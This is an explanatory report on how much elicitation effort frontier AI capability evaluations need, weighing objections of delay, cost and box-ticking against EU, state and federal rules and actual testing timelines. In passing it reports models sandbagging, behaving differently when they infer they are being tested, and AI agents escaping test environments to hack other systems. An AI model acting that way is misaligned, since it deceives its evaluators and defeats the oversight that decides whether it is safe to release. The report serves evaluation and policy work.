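# Release delay and compliance burden as objections to minimum testing effort for frontier AI models

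## What is elicitation effort, and what are the objections to requiring it?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could materially help someone cause severe harm, for example by making a biological weapon or attacking a computer network. Frontier developers, which train the largest and most capable models, run these evaluations before they release a new model. Independent evaluators, including government institutes, also run them. The results inform decisions about whether to release the model and with what safeguards.

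An evaluation's results depend partly on how hard the evaluators try. A model may fail a task when someone asks it once in plain words, but complete it when given a command line, more time and several attempts. Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability. Under-elicitation is testing that falls short of this, which makes the model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is.

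An elicitation minimum is a rule that sets the least effort a developer must put into testing a model before release. Opponents object that such rules delay releases, favour large developers and turn evaluation into box-ticking. Supporters answer that too little testing does more harm than these burdens do, and that it harms people who have no say in how much testing is done.

### What an evaluation can show

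*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, describes how members of this industry body of large developers usually test their models. The method that takes the least effort compares the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests, the developer may stop there. A "bottleneck" assessment tests for a particular skill that experts think is an obstacle for would-be attackers trying to obtain a weapon, such as carrying out laboratory procedures. In a threat simulation, novices work through a harmless stand-in for a whole attack, some with the model and some without, and the evaluators compare how far each group gets.

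When evaluators find nothing alarming, that finding is only as good as the search behind it. A model that completes a task without cheating has shown that it can do the task, but a failure shows only that the model failed under those conditions. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that a measured rate of harmful behaviour depends on the model, the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the sampling method together. Changing the procedure therefore changes the rate, even if the model stays the same.

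The number of attempts alone can change the result of an evaluation. Suppose a model completes one step of a cyberattack in 5% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. An evaluator who tries once will very probably record a failure. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance of success in one attempt. For ten attempts, that is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The evaluator needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

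| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 3% | 26% | 78% | 95% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations go wrong, uses the same three rates as an illustration and warns that real attempts may not be independent. Near-copies of one prompt may all fail for the same reason, while an attacker who learns from each failure may succeed more often than the formula predicts. The survey advises evaluators to fix the number of attempts beforehand so that they can't choose a favourable stopping point later. Evaluators still have to judge whether one success in ten counts as dangerous. It probably does if the attacker can easily check which attempt worked, as with much computer code. It matters less if each failure takes months in a laboratory.

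The same arithmetic shows how much evidence a clean result provides. Ten attempts on the 5% model all fail 60% of the time. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that the model has this 5% ability or has no ability at all. After ten failures, the probability that it has the ability drops only from 50% to about 37%. After 59 failures, it drops below 5%. In practice nobody knows the success rate in advance, so *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calls for a positive control, in which evaluators run their procedure on a reference model known to have the ability and see how often they find it. Even that check overstates the strength of a clean result if the new model behaves differently when it infers that it is being tested.

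### The inputs to effort

Attempts are one input among several:

- Evaluator days: the working time in which testers try an approach, read the failures and try another.
- Test-time compute: the computing a model uses while answering, usually counted in tokens (fragments of words).
- Attempts: the number of times the model tries each task.
- Tools: a command line, internet access, or a "scaffold", the software that runs a model through many steps.
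- Fine-tuning: additional training that brings out an ability which prompting leaves hidden.
- Skilled staff: people who know how to get work out of models, and subject experts who can judge the output.
- A version without refusals: a copy that does not decline dangerous requests, so that testers measure its ability.

The effects of more compute and more attempts compound. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Ten independent attempts would produce at least one success about 97% of the time at the 30% rate, compared with 40% at the 5% rate. An evaluator who limits both compute and attempts can therefore miss an ability that a patient attacker would almost certainly find.

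AISI treats a model's ability as a curve over compute. Its post *More compute, more capability* explains that a score still rising when the test stops is only a lower bound. Evaluators can spend a given budget on one long attempt, which lets the model notice and repair its mistakes, or on many short ones, which raise the chance that one of them works. A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. Extra compute does not always help. On a set of health questions, every model levelled off within its usual budget. The gains seem largest where a model can check its own work.

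Fine-tuning and refusals matter because a model may have an ability that ordinary prompting never shows. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained models to reveal certain abilities only when given a password, then tried to recover those abilities without it. Fine-tuning worked best. When the researchers hid an ability with circuit-breaking, a more stubborn method, only fine-tuning and training against refusals recovered it. They recommend fine-tuning where evaluators can do it, and training against refusals where good examples of the task are lacking. The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping "low-refusal" versions for testing, since even attackers with few resources can often get around a model's refusals. An independent evaluator can hire staff and buy computing time, but only the developer can supply a low-refusal version of a model with private weights.

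Skill is harder to put in a rule. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) describes elicitation as part science and part craft, with methods that transfer poorly between models and tasks. In its checklist, AISI asks researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study, fix gross failures, exhaust promising ways of prompting and report negative as well as positive results. AISI also relates its experiments to attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

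METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published guidelines for elicitation in 2024, and the Frontier Model Forum lists them among its sources. The Forum asks evaluators to sort failures by cause. Failures caused by bad prompts or broken tools are easy to fix and give little evidence of what the model can do. Other failures reflect limits that a particular attacker might overcome in a particular setting, and some reflect real gaps in ability. Sorting failures takes time because a person has to read what the model did.

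More effort can also make a score overstate a model's ability. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns of "overfitting", where testers adjust their prompts to the test questions until the score no longer reflects general ability. This guidance, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends holding back some of the questions, typically 20–30%, and using them only for the final score. It also acknowledges a trade-off between thoroughness and cost, but does not say which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritize.

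### Quantity or standard, testing or blocking

A law could set the minimum as a quantity, such as twenty evaluator days or 50 million tokens per task. An inspector can easily check such a number. But the right number differs between a small update and a large advance, and it changes as models become able to use more compute.

The alternative is a standard, such as the "state of the art" wording in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A standard can cover new methods without a new law, but it leaves room for argument over whether a developer has met it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' published safety policies, quotes one policy that ties elicitation to the resources of likely attackers. The graders gave it 75% on this point and wanted to know what resources the developer assumed those attackers to have and how much compute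 it would use for fine-tuning.

AISI's work on what it calls "minimum informative budgets" falls somewhere between the two. Evaluators check whether adding compute still lets a model solve harder tasks. This rule is a standard, and it yields a number for each model. It needs some care, because *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a levelling-off in task difficulty can mean either that more compute does not help or that the test gives the model no way to use it.

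An elicitation minimum requires developers to test a model, which delays its release for as long as the work takes, whereas a power to block lets a government stop a model because of what it learns, possibly for good. Proposals often contain both. According to Quartz (2026), the framework Anthropic published in June 2026 would require independent testing of the most powerful models and let the government block or delay those that pose catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by US Senate negotiators with a similar power. Objections to letting the government block models therefore don't necessarily apply to requiring developers to test them properly.

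### The objections and the reply

The objection from delay is that nobody can use a model while a rule holds up its release, even though some uses save lives, and that rivals in countries without the rule catch up in the meantime. Developers usually raise this objection. In July 2025 Anthropic argued that regulation should not slow AI's benefits, and named drug discovery, public services and national security. The worry about foreign rivals has wide support in the industry. Su (2026), in *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, reported a letter warning that restrictions could push innovation overseas. The letter, whose signatories included Microsoft and Meta, was about limits on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and not about minimum testing requirements.

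The objection from competition is that a minimum protects companies that are already large, because fixed compliance costs are about the same for every covered developer. If a minimum costs $5 million per release, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it on one release, and a company with $500 million spends 1%. Investors in startups make this argument most often. *The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, says that startups cope worse than "deep-pocketed platforms" with a patchwork of state laws. Perault's *AI Model Facts* says much the same about rules that make developers disclose information, including their safety testing procedures. Neither piece estimates the cost of elicitation itself.

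A more suspicious version of this objection is that large developers want the rules because of this effect. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing in June 2026, Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that the company would be accused of trying to lock in its dominance. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, noted that big American developers were warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models were eroding their commercial edge.

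Box-ticking means meeting the letter of a requirement without achieving its purpose. A developer that must log twenty evaluator days will log them whether or not the testers do anything useful. A fixed rule may also keep skilled people running last year's tests. Anthropic made this case in July 2025, when it called rigid government standards counterproductive because evaluation methods "become outdated within months". Some safety researchers also worry about box-ticking, because if a requirement must be met before launch, staff will be under pressure to finish it quickly and badly. Anthropic has since shifted somewhat. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its June 2026 proposal, goes beyond transparency to independent evaluation and government authority over dangerous releases. The two positions are compatible if the law requires testing but leaves the choice of methods open.

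The reply to these objections comes mostly from safety researchers and public evaluators. They argue that the developer bears the cost of testing and of a late launch, but if it misses a dangerous ability, most of the harm falls on people who neither built the model nor chose to release it. Economists call this an external cost, and a company that counts only its own costs will test less than would be best for everyone, even if it is sincere about safety. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, accepts part of the premise. It says developers may prefer to send too many models for deeper assessment, because missing a harmful ability has worse consequences than running an unnecessary test.

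### The quantities in dispute

Added delay is the calendar time a rule adds to a release beyond what the developer's own testing would have taken. If a developer already tests for two weeks and a law requires three, the added delay is one week, or less if the extra testing overlaps with other work the release is waiting for. Cost covers staff and compute, and the competition argument depends partly on how much of it is fixed. The effect on competition would show up in whether some companies give up frontier models, keep their training runs below the legal threshold, or never enter the market.

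Harm avoided is the hardest to estimate. For a single release it is roughly the product of

- the chance that the model has a dangerous ability,
- the chance that the required effort finds it when the developer's own effort would not have,
- the chance that the finding changes the release or its safeguards, and
- the size of the harm this prevents.

The box-ticking objection claims that the second of these chances is small, meaning that compulsory effort finds little that voluntary effort would have missed. Delay and competition are drawbacks to weigh against the minimum's benefit. If the three chances were 2%, 25% and 50%, which are invented figures, the minimum would change the outcome of one release in 400. If it cost society $10 million per release in testing and lost time, it would break even when the harm prevented in that one case came to $4 billion. If compulsory testing found a missed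 ability only 2.5% of the time, instead of 25%, the break-even figure would be $40 billion.

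## What do current laws and bills require?

How much an elicitation minimum would add to developers' burden depends on what they already have to do. The United States requires little specific testing. California's and New York's laws set no minimum number of testing days, amount of compute or quality of elicitation, and Illinois followed their model in most respects. A bill in Congress would leave a federal official to set minimum requirements later. The European Union's code of practice goes further, calling for state-of-the-art elicitation and giving 20 business days as an example of enough time, but signing it is voluntary.

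### The EU code's standard for elicitation

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and to carry out and document adversarial testing. The Act does not specify how much testing is enough. The detail is in the *Safety & Security Chapter* of a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025.

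Appendix 3.2 of the chapter requires companies that sign the Code to use "at least state-of-the-art techniques" to minimise the risk of under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). The appendix's examples include fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and adjusting test-time compute, scaffolds and tools. The Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice, so a developer can't meet the standard just by testing as thoroughly as its competitors usually do.

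At a minimum, evaluators must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. They must also test the model the way the developer expects customers to use it. For example, if the scenario is a criminal gang breaking into company networks, and such a gang could build a good scaffold and let the model work on each target for days, the evaluators must do the same. If the developer plans to sell the model as part of a coding agent with a command line, the evaluators must give it equivalent tools.

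How much testing this minimum requires depends on the developer's own judgement, because signatories write the scenarios. A developer that assumes an unskilled attacker can justify a weak test. For protecting a model from theft, the same chapter describes the outside attacker as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Appendix 3.2 has no such profile of the attacker whose elicitation the evaluators must match.

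### Time, staff and outside testers

Appendix 3.4 requires the evaluation team to have expertise, which members can show through, for example, a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, a published and recognised evaluation method of their own, or three years' work in the field. The developer must give the team access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to technical details such as its chains of thought. Compute budgets must be "adequate" for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. The team also needs enough engineering help to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower the scores. The appendix gives no figure for compute or headcount.

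Evaluators must have enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The drafters say that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods, but they give this figure as an example, so it isn't a fixed minimum. The time needed varies with the risk and with how new the method is. A developer could argue that eight days were enough to repeat a familiar test on a modest update, but it would struggle to defend eight days for a new kind of biological-weapons test on a much stronger model. The figure will probably work as a default that developers have to explain departing from, especially since the drafters dropped the performance indicators from earlier versions.

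The same appendix also requires signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators and give them adequate access, time and resources. Appendix 3.5 exempts a developer that searches early and finds nobody qualified. One example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable, but it doesn't have to wait for an evaluator. Small and medium-sized companies can ask for support from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules.

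A developer can also skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Under Appendix 2, the reference can be a model that was on the market before the Code appeared, or one that later passed the full assessment and whose report the AI Office has received. The developer must know the reference model well and have no other reason to doubt its safety. The new model then qualifies if it meets three conditions:

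- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference on light benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous ability in question, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

This exemption gives developers an incentive to elicit the new model's capabilities poorly, because lower scores make it easier to qualify. The drafters partly guard against this by requiring developers to run the benchmarks under the Code's rules for model evaluations and leave a wide safety margin for measurement error. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessment it skipped. The exemption mostly helps with small updates and weaker models, since a new flagship model normally outscores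 its predecessors.

The full standard applies to the assessment that a signatory completes before putting a model on the market. Checks during development can be lighter, and the signatory needn't repeat earlier tests that are still appropriate. The signatory itself decides whether the risks are acceptable. If it concludes that they aren't, it must add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead.

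### A voluntary code and a binding Act

A company that doesn't sign the Code must still obey the AI Act. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply, while other providers must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting their duties. The Code is therefore likely to influence what the Commission expects of companies that haven't signed it. A non-signatory would find it easier to defend a different testing method than to defend much less testing.

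Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, August 2026) reported that the Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Of these powers, evaluation matters most for elicitation, because the Commission could find an ability that the developer's own tests missed.

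The Commission needs skilled evaluators to use that power well. When the Code was published, the chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and speed up recruitment. They had written the chapter assuming it would cover only 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to raise the threshold or add other criteria.

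The first cases may concern how developers contain their tests, and so may not settle how thorough those tests must be. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

### California's move from testing to transparency

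In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to test models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Before release, a developer would have had to assess whether its model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Even this bill set no minimum number of days or amount of compute for testing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it focused on the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security.

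The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, then made a narrower proposal, which he added to an existing bill called SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, described the proposal as a package of transparency requirements and whistleblower protections. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), reproduced in AGORA, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its testing-related duties apply to "large frontier developers", those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large developer must publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and how it uses third parties to assess that risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk that the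 model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, either before or when it releases a new model. The law doesn't specify how the developer must elicit the model's abilities, for how long, or with how much compute. A large developer that used no outside evaluators could say so and still meet the disclosure duty, unless it had committed in its framework to using them.

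The minimum in California is therefore whatever testing the developer commits to in its own framework. If the framework promises outside evaluators 15 working days with each new model and the developer gives them five, the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for the violation. But the developer can also change the promise to five days without anyone's approval. If the change is material, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Public embarrassment may discourage such a change, but a developer that promised little from the start avoids it.

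The ban on false or misleading statements adds a small constraint. A developer can't call its elicitation state of the art if it knows that isn't true, although the law protects statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that makes no claim about its elicitation has less risk of violating the ban.

### The testing records New York gave up

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stronger bill. An early version, published by the New York State Senate in 2025, would have required a large developer to describe in detail how it tested for an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The description had to explain how the tests covered misuse and modification of the model, use with more computing power, and combination with other software. These conditions overlap with fine-tuning, test-time compute and tools, the main inputs to elicitation. The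 bill did not specify how much of each input developers had to use in testing, but if a developer ignored one, the omission would have been visible in its description.

The developer also had to record its specific tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure, and keep those records while the model was in use and for five years afterward. An auditor could then see that evaluators had given a model, say, ten attempts with no tools, and repeat the test with a hundred attempts and a command line. *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, shows that the legislature kept this duty in the version it passed in June 2025. That version also barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

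After negotiations with the governor, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* no longer requires a large developer to keep test records that would let others repeat its work, or bars it from releasing a model because of the risk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) explains that the final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, repealed and replaced the 2025 article. The act now closely follows California's law. A large developer must publish a framework, comply with it and summarise its risk assessments at release. The final law also omits the annual independent audit required in the early print, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million in the early print to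 $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million.

The amendment also changed which companies have the main duties. The early version applied them to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. The final law applies them to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same threshold California uses. A company that has spent $2 billion on training but has little revenue would have had every duty under the early version, but under the final law it only has to publish a basic transparency report, report safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

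New York's law kept some provisions that California's lacks. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in the framework. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules and consider additional reporting requirements. The office might ask developers to publish more about their elicitation, but it's doubtful that it could require them to do more of it. To operate a frontier model in the state, large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the office's costs. The statement covers ownership and contact details, not test results. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

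### Audits in Illinois

Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) considers the three laws very similar in scope and substance, apart from Illinois's audits. This suggests that Illinois also leaves the amount of elicitation to the developer.

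Illinois's frontier AI law introduces annual compliance audits. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year must hire an independent third party to conduct them, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

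How much these audits help elicitation depends on what auditors examine. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls them safety audits of frontier models, which might suggest that auditors test the models themselves. Latham & Watkins's term, "compliance audit", suggests the narrower job of checking whether the developer did what it was supposed to do. Such an auditor could discover that a developer promised 15 days of testing and gave five, but would have little to report if the developer had promised only five, even if five days were far too few.

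The preference for published frameworks extends beyond these three states. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, finds an emerging consensus that developers should implement and publish them, and cites a bill in Michigan as one example. Legislators have chosen disclosure partly because it lets outsiders compare developers without writing a test method into law.

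### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal could produce a real minimum, although the bill doesn't contain one. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. The bill's duties increase with a developer's size, and each group must also meet the duties of the groups above it in this table:

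| Group | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Transparency report at release, incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Published framework that meets federal minimum requirements, annual compliance audit, registration |
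| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The federal bill's thresholds would cover different companies from the state laws. A developer with $60 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in AI spending would need a framework and an audit under the bill, but would fall below the states' $500 million revenue threshold. A developer that had $600 million in revenue last year and has spent $300 million on AI would count as large in California but not under the bill.

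The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to issue minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, and would require a review of them at least once a year. The rules would have to cover every subject that the bill requires in a framework, including how a developer assesses whether each model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary could therefore require a standard of elicitation like the EU's, or even a set number of days of testing, but could also require developers only to describe their method. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* calls the rulemaking authority "narrow", so a developer might challenge a detailed testing rule in court.

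Very large developers would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private body with a federal licence, to judge whether their policies and safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Under the bill, risk mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That comparison is hard to make without a good estimate of what the model can do, so the verifier would have a reason to look at elicitation.

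An organisation seeking a licence would have to submit its benchmarks and methods and explain how it will keep them up to date. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if new technology made those methods obsolete, and would also set minimum requirements for the assessments themselves. These provisions are meant to avoid writing one fixed method into law. The bill defines an assessment as a review of the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards. A verifier would have access to the developer's systems and might run its own tests, but the bill doesn't clearly require it to.

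The verifier must report at least every six months. If it finds the developer's elicitation too weak, it can recommend corrections. The developer then has 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier has seven more days to give an opinion on whether it is adequate. The bill doesn't tie this cycle to releases, so a developer could launch a model in March and have the verifier assess it in a report due in June, unless the Under Secretary ordered an earlier assessment. This would add little delay, but the public might be using a model before the verifier had looked at it closely.

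Under a separate provision of the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order with a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary's order would be the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model on these grounds. This emergency power depends on someone finding the danger, so weak elicitation would undermine it too.

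Penalties would be heavier than under state laws. Violating the transparency or verification duties would cost up to $1 million per violation per day, and defying an emergency order could cost $10 million a day. In return, developers would get one national set of rules. The bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, auditing, verification or incident reporting, and the summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

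Even if Congress passed the bill quickly, a minimum would not take effect soon. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and the Under Secretary used the full 180 days, the framework rules would be issued at the end of June 2027. Developers would not need a framework until January 2028. Very large developers would have to hire a verifier within a year after the first suitable one was licensed. In mid-September 2026, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor.

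### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic has made three proposals since June 2026, and they differ in strength. Its June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would require outside testing, which neither California nor New York requires.

In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would not have required evaluators to have a licence, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026). The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

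Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) went further, calling for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. It also proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Of the American proposals described here, this comes closest to a fixed period. But it restricts one internal use of a model and doesn't set how much elicitation evaluators must do or how many testers must work during the wait.

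### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who is covered | Testing effort required | Power to block release | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | State-of-the-art evaluation and adversarial testing, with no quantity | Commission can restrict market access | Binding; Commission can enforce since August 2026 |
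| EU Code of Practice | Providers that sign | State-of-the-art elicitation that matches likely attackers and expected use; 20 business days as an example | None of its own; signatories judge whether risks are acceptable | Voluntary; published July 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Assessment before release, with records that others could replicate | Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Vetoed September 2024 |
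| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most testing duties only above $500 million in revenue | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | None | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE, 2025 bill | Developers with over $100 million in training compute costs | Detailed testing protocol, with records that others could replicate | Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Replaced by the 2026 amendment |
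| New York RAISE, as amended | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | None based on risk | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audit duty above $500 million in revenue | Published framework; annual compliance audit from 2028 | None apparent | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Three groups above 10²⁶ operations, by revenue and spending | Minimum requirements left to rulemaking; licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Emergency orders of 45 or 90 days | Bill in the House |
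| Anthropic's June framework | The most powerful models | Independent testing | Government can block or delay | Company proposal |
| Anthropic's October draft | Frontier developers | Outside evaluation without licensed evaluators | Only after showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Leaked draft; Anthropic promised revisions |
| Amodei's November principles | Frontier developers | Risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside laboratories | Government can block risky training | Proposal |

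## How much would a minimum testing period delay releases?

A rule requiring 20 business days of testing, the EU code's example of enough time, would rarely delay a release by that long, because only testing beyond what the developer already does counts as added delay:

added delay = required testing after the final version − testing the developer already does then

A minimum testing period delays a release only if the developer would otherwise test for less time. Under a 20-business-day minimum, a developer that already tests its final version for 10 business days would release the model 10 business days (two calendar weeks) later, while one that already tests for 25 would have no delay.

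Some of the extra testing can happen while the developer does other work to prepare the release. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) points out in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that a developer also has to build filters against dangerous requests, design the product, arrange secure hosting with cloud companies and deal with lawyers. If that work takes 15 business days anyway and evaluators can test at the same time, a 20-day minimum adds five days instead of ten.

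### Earlier versions and queues

Testing earlier versions shrinks the delay further. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout its training. Suppose a rule lets evaluators spend up to 8 of the 20 days on a late checkpoint. That leaves 12 days for testing the final version, so the developer that already tests for 10 days would release two business days later.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a testing period before internal use and lists three points at which it could start: the first checkpoint, the final one, or any checkpoint similar enough to the version the developer ends up using. Starting from the first checkpoint would almost eliminate the delay, but evaluators might spend most of their time on a much weaker model. Requiring similarity is a reasonable compromise, provided evaluators repeat their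 most important tests on the final version, which might be able to do things that the earlier checkpoint couldn't.

A shortage of evaluators lengthens the delay. Suppose a law requires an independent evaluator to do the 20 business days of testing, and the only qualified team can test one model at a time. Two developers finish models on the same day, and each would otherwise have released after 10 days. The developer that goes first releases 10 days late. The second waits 20 days for its turn and releases 30 days late, and a third would release 50 days late.

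In December 2026, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service, put worldwide spending on AI at more than £2 trillion a year and AISI's funding at £80 million (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). AISI therefore gets about £1 for every £25,000 spent on AI. Developers can book evaluators in advance, but a training run that finishes late may miss its testing slot.

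### How long evaluators have had

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, down from months. For GPT-4, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before the March 2023 release.

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the testing times that developers and evaluators disclosed up to April 2026. An AI model did the research and the author spot-checked it, so it may contain errors, but most entries quote a developer's system card (the document describing a new model's tests) or an evaluator's report. The last column below subtracts each testing period, in business days, from 20.

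| Model and release date | Outside evaluator | Time for testing | Business days short of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | 15 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 15 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 5 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week | At least 15 |
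| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | 17 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 14 |

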